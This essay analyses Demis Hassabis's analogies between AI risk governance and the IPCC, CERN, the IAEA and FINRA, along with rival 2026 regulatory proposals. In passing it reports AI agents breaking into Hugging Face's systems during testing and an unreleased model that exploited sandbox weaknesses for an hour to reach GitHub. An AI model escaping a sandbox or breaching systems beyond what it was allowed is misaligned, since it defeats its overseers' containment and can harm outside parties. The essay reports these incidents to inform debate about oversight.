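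Hassabis could reply that AI will speed up safety research too, by designing tests and checking other models. It may well do so, but it will also speed up the development of the systems that need testing. Safety research will narrow the gap only if AI helps it more than it helps that development.

Two Google announcements in the autumn of 2026 show how tight the schedule has become. On 13 October, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which explains how it had handled the model's dangers. The accompanying report runs to more than 90 pages. Fifteen days later, Google announced a stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

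## The comparison with climate assessment

Hassabis wants AI researchers to study AI's dangers carefully and tell governments how sure they are about them, as climate scientists have done with climate change for nearly forty years. He made the comparison in a Guardian interview in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* quotes much of what he said.

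Hassabis made the comparison partly because he thought AI's dangers deserved no less attention than climate change and the world's other big problems. He said governments had taken too long to coordinate a response to warming, and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". He did not think the models of 2023 were dangerous, but he thought the next few generations might be, once they could plan and remember.

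He also suggested starting with "something like the IPCC", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and eventually building up to a shared research laboratory and a body of inspectors. He added that none of the existing models was "directly applicable" to AI, though they offered "valuable lessons".

These two ideas are in tension. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half. So the delay Hassabis regretted happened while the IPCC was doing its job, and mostly doing it well. Governments had the science but struggled to agree on who should cut emissions and who should pay. Ministers could likewise act too late on AI even if a first-rate scientific panel warned them in good time. One Slashdot reader asked whether AI risk would also be "actively campaigned against by the people most responsible for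 it". That was unfair to Hassabis, who was asking for oversight of his own industry, but the climate precedent does include lobbying by oil companies.

### How the IPCC expresses doubt

Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and almost every government belongs to it. Every six or seven years, volunteer scientists assess the published research; the IPCC does no research of its own. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and dealt with about 78,000 review comments. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, but a determined delegation can still get a sentence softened. This process makes the summaries slow to produce and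 sometimes bland, but it also makes it awkward for governments to dispute them later, because their own delegates approved the text.

The authors use fixed terms for how likely something is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
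| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Hassabis has called the risk "non-zero," and Lila Ibrahim told Fortune it was "not zero." Both descriptions are consistent with every row of this table. Hassabis has also called the risk "non-negligible," which rules out only some part of the bottom row, and he has not said which part.

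The IPCC's own terms would not work well for extinction either. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster's 0.38% would count as "exceptionally unlikely" and the median AI expert's 3% as "extremely unlikely". Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% would be "unlikely". A minister who read that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity would probably relax, although Hinton's figure is about the risk of one round of Russian roulette. The IPCC designed its scale mainly for findings about the climate, where the difference between 90% and 99% matters a great deal, and it has no separate terms for one in 200 and one in a million.

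Other scales distinguish more finely between low probabilities. The British government's National Risk Register, which ranks emergencies such as pandemics and floods, divides likelihoods into bands at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The estimates from the superforecaster, the AI expert and Hinton would fall into three different bands. The comparison is rough because the register covers only the next few years, but Hassabis could choose a similar band without claiming the precision he objects to.

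### When the IPCC gives no probability

The IPCC's own rules offer Hassabis a better defence. Besides likelihood, IPCC authors report their confidence in a finding, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea et al., 2010) explains what to do when they know too little to give a probability. If scientists barely understand a process or cannot measure it, IPCC authors should describe the evidence and agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on. As knowledge improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and only then a probability.

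The IPCC's phrase "limited evidence, low agreement" would fairly summarize what anyone knows about AI catastrophe, and it is close to what Hassabis told the Hard Fork podcast. He refused to give a p(doom), and an IPCC author might well have done the same.

But when the IPCC gives no probability for a risk, it usually describes the risk in more detail than Hassabis does. In 2021 it put the likely rise in sea level by 2100, under very high emissions, at 0.63 to 1.01 metres. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because nobody understood the ice sheets well enough, and gave no probability for it. That looks much like Hassabis's "non-zero", but it includes a height, a date, an emissions scenario and a physical cause, so an engineer designing a sea wall can use it. For his warning to be as useful, Hassabis would have to describe the catastrophe he cannot rule out, say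 by when it might happen and explain what would cause it.

### How readers misread the terms

The public misinterprets even defined terms. The psychologist David Budescu has tested this in a series of experiments. In the largest, reported in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, to read eight sentences from an IPCC report and give the probability each one conveyed. One sentence was that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but only a small minority gave an answer in that range, and most took it to mean around 70%.

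People tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In an earlier American experiment, published in 2009, giving people the IPCC's table of definitions didn't correct this. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", did help. In the 2014 study, it brought people's answers closer to the official meanings and helped them distinguish between the terms, and this pattern held across countries.

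This kind of misreading makes well-established climate findings sound doubtful, but with AI catastrophe it would probably make the risk sound higher than the speaker meant. If an expert called extinction "very unlikely" and meant 3%, many people might take that to mean 20% or 30%. Anyone worried about causing needless alarm therefore has a reason to add the number. Hassabis's own words have no official numerical range, so nobody can check whether a reader has understood them.

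### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to the UK government, he is advised by nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As at the IPCC, the authors work from existing research, but the nominees only advise, and governments do not meet to negotiate the text line by line.

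The procedures require the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The January 2025 edition described the disagreement about loss of control in words. It found broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control, but experts differed about the next several years. Some thought such a scenario implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest possibility that deserved attention because it would be so severe. This is more informative than Hassabis's "nobody knows" because it shows the range of opinion. But "modest" has no percentage attached, so two readers could interpret it quite differently.

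### The UN panel

The UN body is closer to what Hassabis described. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals and not for their governments. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, covering topics from farming to deepfakes (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's remit, which is a large omission for anyone worried about catastrophe.

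The July report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's means of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It does not say how likely this is, and it has no likelihood scale like the IPCC's. It does say that the danger of losing control grows significantly as people give systems more freedom to act, so governments learn what increases the risk but not how large it is. When the report came out, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is true and worth saying, but people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% could both agree with it.

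The panel does use forecasts for the economy. It quotes estimates that differ by a factor of ten, then cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters whose median forecast for its productivity measure in 2030 was roughly 1.2% a year. Those respondents were also guessing about an unprecedented future, yet the panel cites no such survey on catastrophe, although the 2022 tournament would have provided one. Hassabis likewise gives odds for the arrival of AGI but none for disaster. The panel's reasons may be diplomatic, because 40 people, drawn from every region, had to agree at least broadly on the text.

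In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a shorter brief on a single incident from that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief and described how it handles uncertainty. The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that people will keep control. This is a clearer statement of doubt than "non-zero", because it guards against both wrong conclusions a reader might draw.

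Some of the panel's members sounded more like Hassabis. At an event in New York on 21 September, a reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before the decade was out. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio asked people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. His answer is more useful than hers, because fear is sometimes the right response to evidence and his distinction helps people tell when it is. Yet the panel's own press release that day warned that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling".

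In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson object to the brief on different grounds. They argue that it treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI models, and they criticise the panel's "structural opacity". Their criticism of the brief's emphasis is fair, though the press release did say that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The dispute shows how much a scientific panel decides by choosing which incident to study and what to call it.

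### Where the analogy breaks down

Climate scientists share a theory of how carbon dioxide warms the planet. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that the gas traps heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm if the amount in the air doubled. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, thermometer records from around the world go back to about 1850, and ice cores take the record back some 800,000 years. Even so, progress has been slow. In 1979 an American panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, and it took until 2021 for the IPCC to halve that range, to a likely 2.5 to 4°C.

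AI researchers have no equation that predicts danger from computing power. They do have trend lines for AI's abilities, but these go back only a few years and don't measure harm. An IPCC for AI would therefore spend much of its time reporting disagreement, at least at first. This would still be useful, because governments need to know what experts disagree about, but they should not expect the panel to converge on an answer as climate science did.

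AI also changes much faster than the climate. The July report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a seven-year assessment cycle like the IPCC's, even the slower rate would mean twelve doublings, or a roughly 4,000-fold increase. The trend may well not last that long, but a report written for the start of the cycle would still be of little use by the end. With annual reports, the increase from one report to the next would be a more manageable threefold to eightfold, approximately. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) pointed out that the need for "timely and adaptive outputs" set the panel apart from most scientific panels.

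The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works quickly. It answered the summer's incident with a brief by September, issued as an "advance unedited version", and plans its next annual report for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. This speed is possible partly because the UN has no power to review or approve the panel's findings. But the IPCC's slow approval process also ties governments to its conclusions, and without a similar process, governments may not feel bound by the AI panel's findings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

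The most serious difference is who holds the evidence. Oil companies had private knowledge too. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that the company's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s onwards. But outsiders could measure air temperature without asking Exxon, whereas they can't measure what an unreleased AI model does. According to the July report, private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and confidence in safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

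The report's section on cyberattacks, for example, relies heavily on Anthropic's account of how its Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Some outside confirmation came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders could check the bugs in Firefox, but they have no comparable way to check a company's private tests of whether its models are deceptive.

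Hassabis was therefore right that no existing model was directly applicable, and this caveat matters more than he suggested. The IPCC can rely on published research because most of the important climate research is published. A similar panel for AI would first need the right to see evidence that companies, including his own, prefer to keep private. Without that right, its reports would be limited by what the companies chose to share.

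### Erring on the side of least drama

Climate science also offers a less comfortable lesson for people who recommend restraint. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) considered the charge that climate scientists were alarmists and concluded that the scientists had more often been too cautious. In several important respects, the climate had changed faster than the IPCC projected. Sea level, for example, rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate had been under 2 millimetres. Brysse and colleagues also found some overestimates, but fewer. They call the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama".

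They suggest that it comes from the norms of science. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and calm, so they ask for more evidence before making a frightening claim than a dull one. They also know that people will remember a false alarm. Each may be behaving responsibly, but if they all lean the same way, the published estimate comes out too low.

Leaving things out can have the same effect. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It stated that this range excluded any rapid acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists couldn't yet model. But anyone who took 59 centimetres as the worst case was in effect counting that danger as zero. The same could happen with AI if a government lists the harms that have numbers and leaves out catastrophe because nobody will estimate it. Hassabis means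 "I don't know" when he refuses to give a probability, but a budget has no way to record that uncertainty.

Brysse and colleagues studied only a handful of cases, and scientists sometimes err in the other direction. Several of the climate models available for the IPCC's 2021 report projected too much warming, and the IPCC had to correct for it. It is also unclear whether AI experts share the bias. They have often underestimated AI's abilities, and the UN panel notes that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. But underestimating what AI can do isn't the same as underestimating the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who forecast extinction tend to be those already worried about it.

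Hassabis doesn't quite fit the pattern of scientists who err on the side of least drama. Such a scientist should be as cautious about promising great benefits as about predicting catastrophe, and Hassabis is cautious only about catastrophe. Still, the climate record shows that cautious wording doesn't guarantee accuracy. If he chooses his words about catastrophe for their restraint, he should expect them to understate the risk more often than they overstate it.

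By February 2025, Hassabis had become gloomier about the climate precedent. At a summit in Paris that month, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI that critics had already called toothless. He told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that rules for AI would work only if most nations agreed to them, and that this seemed "very difficult for the world to do". In 2023 he had used climate change as an example of a delay that people could avoid by starting early, but now he used it to explain why they might not manage to. "Just look at climate," he said. "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well."

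## CERN, nuclear inspection and a standards body

A panel like the IPCC can tell governments what scientists know, but it can't build or inspect anything. Hassabis has also called for a shared laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva, and for inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In July 2026 he made a much smaller proposal, for an American body that would test frontier models before release.

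### What CERN is

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954, when no country in Europe could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. It now has about 25 member states. Each has one vote on the governing council and pays according to its national income. Scientists from universities around the world use the machines. In 2012 two separate teams using different detectors found the Higgs boson, so each could check the other's result. Under its founding convention, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results public.

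Hassabis has compared two different projects to CERN. In the Guardian interview of October 2023, he meant an international laboratory for AI safety research. In a 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, he meant the building of AGI itself. He told her that in his ideal world, the best scientists would collaborate in "a kind of CERN-like effort" and make sure they understood each step on the way to AGI, according to a transcript published by Versolexis. He thought this might take one or two decades longer.

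A CERN for safety could exist alongside the race between companies, because it would only study what they build. A CERN for AGI would have to replace that race, because if Google and OpenAI carried on as before, they would reach AGI before a careful international laboratory that took an extra decade.

### Testing the comparison

Google DeepMind staff, including Lewis Ho and Joslyn Barnhart, examined the idea of a CERN-style project for AI safety before Hassabis proposed it to the Guardian. Their July 2023 paper with Robert Trager and other colleagues, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, considered four possible bodies. One would build expert consensus, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a third would spread access to the technology. The fourth was an "AI Safety Project" modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN.

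Ho and colleagues saw a good economic case for the safety project. Everyone benefits from safety research, so each company has a reason to leave it to others, and a joint laboratory could give researchers more computing power than a university can. But they also thought the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention. It would also need access to those models, which the companies might refuse for commercial or security reasons. Physicists at CERN don't have this access problem, because they own the machine they are studying.

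A CERN that built its own frontier models would avoid the access problem, but it would be extremely expensive. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a European version and estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. CERN itself runs on less than $2 billion a year. Yet Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres, roughly seven times the European project's annual budget. Governments could probably fund good safety research, but to build AGI first they would almost certainly need the companies to contribute their chips and staff.

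Governments also cooperate at CERN partly because the Higgs boson has no military use and nobody can sell it. An advanced AI model may be able to find flaws in an enemy's computer systems, so a defence ministry would want to have it and to keep it from other members. Open publication would be even harder. Physicists can publish measurements of the Higgs boson without endangering anyone, but a laboratory that published a model able to help make biological weapons would give everyone permanent access to it. An AI project would therefore have to keep some of its most important work secret, and its members would have to trust one another with it.

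A single project would also concentrate power. If it succeeded, one organisation would control the world's most capable system, with no rival of similar strength to check it. Shared governance would help, because no member could give orders alone, but the country hosting the computers could seize them in a crisis. A race between companies could also end with a single winner, which would answer to its shareholders and its own government. An international council looks better than that, so long as its members keep real control of the computers.

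### The inspectors

CERN has no power over anyone else's accelerator. A joint laboratory that tried to make AGI safer by going slowly would need something to stop others from going faster, which would be the job of Hassabis's proposed inspectors. In 2023 he suggested that a body like the IAEA might one day audit AI systems. By early 2025 he was describing three institutions: a CERN for AGI, an inspectorate to monitor and deal with unsafe projects, and, above both, a body in which many countries would decide how to use the technology.

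The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the records. If the two do not match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

Nuclear inspection works as well as it does because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and difficult to produce. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Few companies can make one, and a data centre big enough to train a frontier model uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. But the same chips also run search engines and weather forecasts, so an inspector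 who counted them would still not know what they were being used for. Once a model is trained, the dangerous thing is a computer file, which, unlike plutonium, a thief can copy.

The IAEA's record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that the agency's inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled its inspectors and later tested a bomb. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many feared in the 1960s, and inspections are part of the reason.

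The nuclear bargain also exempted the countries that mattered most. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to build any. The equivalent powers in AI are the United States and China. An inspectorate that left them out would miss nearly all the frontier models, so Hassabis's version would need both countries to accept inspection from the start, which the treaty did not require of the nuclear powers. The treaty came into force in 1970, 13 years after the IAEA was founded, and Hassabis expects AGI in about four years.

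### What he told Cleo Abram

Hassabis conceded to Abram that AI development had not followed his ideal. Language had turned out to be much easier for AI than even optimists expected, and after ChatGPT's success the laboratories were in a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into", with competition between the United States and China adding to the pressure. He called himself a pragmatic engineer as well as a scientist, and said that people had to make the best of their situation.

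He also saw benefits in the way things had gone. Progress was faster, and the public could try systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, which gave society time to get used to them. He thought that no developer, however good its in-house tests, could fully understand a system until millions of people had stress-tested it. If that is right, scientists working quietly in a CERN for AGI would have missed many of their own system's faults, and there is also a limit to what anyone can learn from pre-release testing, the main thing he went on to propose.

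### The July 2026 essay, step by step

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a "Standards Body" for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year and had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival laboratories (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

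The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class". Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it released its models for download. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, including those from start-ups and universities. Hassabis expected companies to value the label for its prestige. Some might, but others could keep a model's scores just below the thresholds to stay exempt.

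Frontier laboratories would then voluntarily share new models "up to 30 days before release". Government agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk abilities, and tests of AI agents could also check for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. The body would also encourage laboratories to publish technical details, vet key staff, protect their systems from hackers and fund enough safety research.

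Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could quickly become compulsory for any frontier model entering the US market. The laboratories would also have to work with the standards body on serious weaknesses found after release.

The companies would help design the first tests, which the body would update perhaps every quarter. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them private. Privacy matters because a developer who knows the tests can train a model on them, deliberately or not, and the model may then pass without being safe in other situations.

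Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and people from the open-source community on the board, and told Axios that the independent members should have a majority and include Turing Award winners. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories. He didn't say what evidence would justify a slowdown or who would decide.

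The last power would be the most important and the hardest to use. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking American antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from fixing markets. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, therefore wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety. He also thinks only legislation can make membership compulsory and the body's rules binding.

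### FINRA and its record

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and took its present form in 2007. Firms that deal with the public must join and pay for it. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. Thomas had suggested the same model for AI in April 2026. Thomas also describes similar bodies for the electricity grid and horse racing.

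The best argument for a private regulator is practical. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He also points out that presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but cannot remove the board of a private body, so a private regulator might be more independent of politics than a public one.

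The standards body might not be independent of the industry. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects some of the complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to obey the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring cases over investments, so it has an interest in finding fault, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled none.

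FINRA also missed much bigger problems. Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford ran two of the largest frauds in American history, and both did business through firms that FINRA supervised. The SEC, the government's own regulator, missed these frauds too.

An AI standards body would probably face more pressure from its funders than FINRA does. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA, so it can usually offend one without worrying about its budget. If six AI laboratories funded a standards body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, and any of them could leave as long as membership was voluntary.

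### Who pays and who writes the rules

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare the plan to the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the banks' own products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that turned out to be worthless. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let industry pay for shared testing equipment, but want only neutral sources to fund the work of defining "safe".

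Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer had much influence over the budget. This would spread the cost only partly, because Google is both a supplier and a developer. He relies more on the board to limit industry influence. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, and he wants public members to have a similar majority of two or three. He disagrees with Hassabis about who the public members should be. He thinks they need judgment and the nerve to challenge a company, and that an activist investor may have more of both than a Turing Award winner.

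Exempting start-ups and academics answers only part of the charge of regulatory capture, though The Decoder thought it avoided the charge. The exemption addresses the concern that established companies will use regulation to hold back smaller ones. It does nothing to stop big companies from persuading the regulator to go easy on them, which is mainly what FINRA's critics complain about.

### Thirty days, and only before release

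Kahn reported that companies would submit their models at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which makes 30 the maximum. A laboratory could satisfy his wording by submitting a model three days before release. Even the full 30 days would be tight in the present race. In the autumn of 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon 28 days after Argon, so testers who started on Argon the day it was announced could still have been testing it when Google announced its stronger successor.

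Hassabis could reply that a month is much better than nothing, and that a longer delay would make companies less willing to volunteer. A one-month limit is a reasonable start, but this is a weak reason to keep it once passing becomes compulsory.

A more serious problem is that AI systems can do damage before their release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing. According to Kahn, the model had instructions to post its results on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox until it could get there. A test 30 days before release would have come too late. It would also come too late for a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research, although Hassabis himself wrote that people would need strong safeguards to control systems that improve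 themselves.

Thomas answers this well by proposing that examiners audit a laboratory's whole process, from choosing the data to monitoring the finished product, and apply the tests to models that only the developer uses. This would add a lot to Hassabis's plan without changing its basic structure. Thomas also considers enforcement the least developed part of the proposals so far, because nobody has explained what would happen to a company that disputed or ignored a failed test.

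Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, objected to the voluntary stage. He understood the pragmatic case for it but told reporters that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, along with independent audits. Hassabis's condition for making the tests compulsory was that they be effective and robust, but he gave no date and no way to tell when the body had met that condition. He also told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber abilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. On that timetable, the body would have to be set up, show that its tests work and make them compulsory by about the start of 2028.

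### An American body for the whole world

Hassabis hoped that the American scheme would lead to shared international standards. He had reason to start there, since several of the leading laboratories are American and foreign companies want American customers. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries in practice rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. But a government that built a model for its own army would not need the US market, and that model might be as dangerous as any other.

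Open models are another gap, because a determined American could download a Chinese one regardless of the rules. Thomas would require US businesses that run open models to use only those on a list of tested models. He thinks companies account for most of the use and much of the risk. This might work for ordinary firms, but it would not stop a terrorist from using an untested model.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept an American body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards. Google's suggested solution is for countries to recognise each other's approvals. Thomas thinks this could last, but each country would first need testers that the others trusted.

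### Google's version and Amodei's

Google had published its own plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), on 25 June, 19 days before Hassabis's essay. It also proposes a regulator based on FINRA, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), but Google asked for less than Hassabis did, and on a slower schedule. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether a company had followed its own safety rules, working from a fixed set of documents. The company could deal with any findings before the auditors finished their report, which would stay confidential. Audits of the models themselves would come "in the longer term".

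Google's policy staff also wrote that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out on AI's life-changing benefits". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement on extinction that Hassabis signed. Tech Policy Press objected, in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, that the company was helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending the rules.

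Dario Amodei of Anthropic had gone further than either on 10 June. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft may fly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the details, including fines that rise with repeated offences and depend on a company's worldwide revenue.

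| | Hassabis | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Government |
| Which models | Those above benchmark scores that the body sets | At first, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending |
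| First step | Voluntary testing before release | Yearly audits of company procedures | Compulsory testing, publication and outside review |
| Power to stop a release | Later, if a model fails | Later, through binding standards | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is significant |

Hassabis's benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is closer to what people worry about than the number of calculations used to train it. But a company knows that number roughly before training begins, when there is no model to test. A regulator that wanted to inspect the training itself would need something like Anthropic's threshold, at least as a first alert.

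According to Axios, the two men differed mainly on who should hold the authority. The FAA's history suggests this difference is smaller than it looks, because a government regulator may also have to rely on the company it regulates when the company has most of the experts. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But the FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months. Hassabis asked laboratories to work with the standards body on problems found after release, but did not say that the body could order a model off the market.

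Amodei has interests too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse his company of seeking rules that protect its lead, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Google is open to much the same suspicion, since its plan would give the industry a share in writing the rules.

### What became of the proposal

The first reactions were warm. Kahn reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis's former co-founder, endorsed the idea, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Many of these supporters sell AI, and their approval may mean that the plan was sensible or that they did not expect it to constrain them much. Carmi Levy, a technology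 analyst, took the harsher view and called it a "self-serving roadmap".

The US government had seemed unlikely to support a standards body. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that nobody there wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). The next month the administration used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, with no settled procedure for releasing them. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call", and some other technology leaders also wanted a more predictable process.

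Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reprinted the story. It was unclear how the agency would be funded or what tests it would run. The SEC knows how to supervise self-regulators but, as Thomas notes, has neither the expertise nor the security arrangements to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The government's existing testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director after he or she had spent about three months in the job.

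The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information reported that the order had stalled (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In September Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argued from the history of finance that self-regulation can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, 2026). Hassabis had hoped to see the standards body at work by the end of the year, but by early December there was no sign of it.

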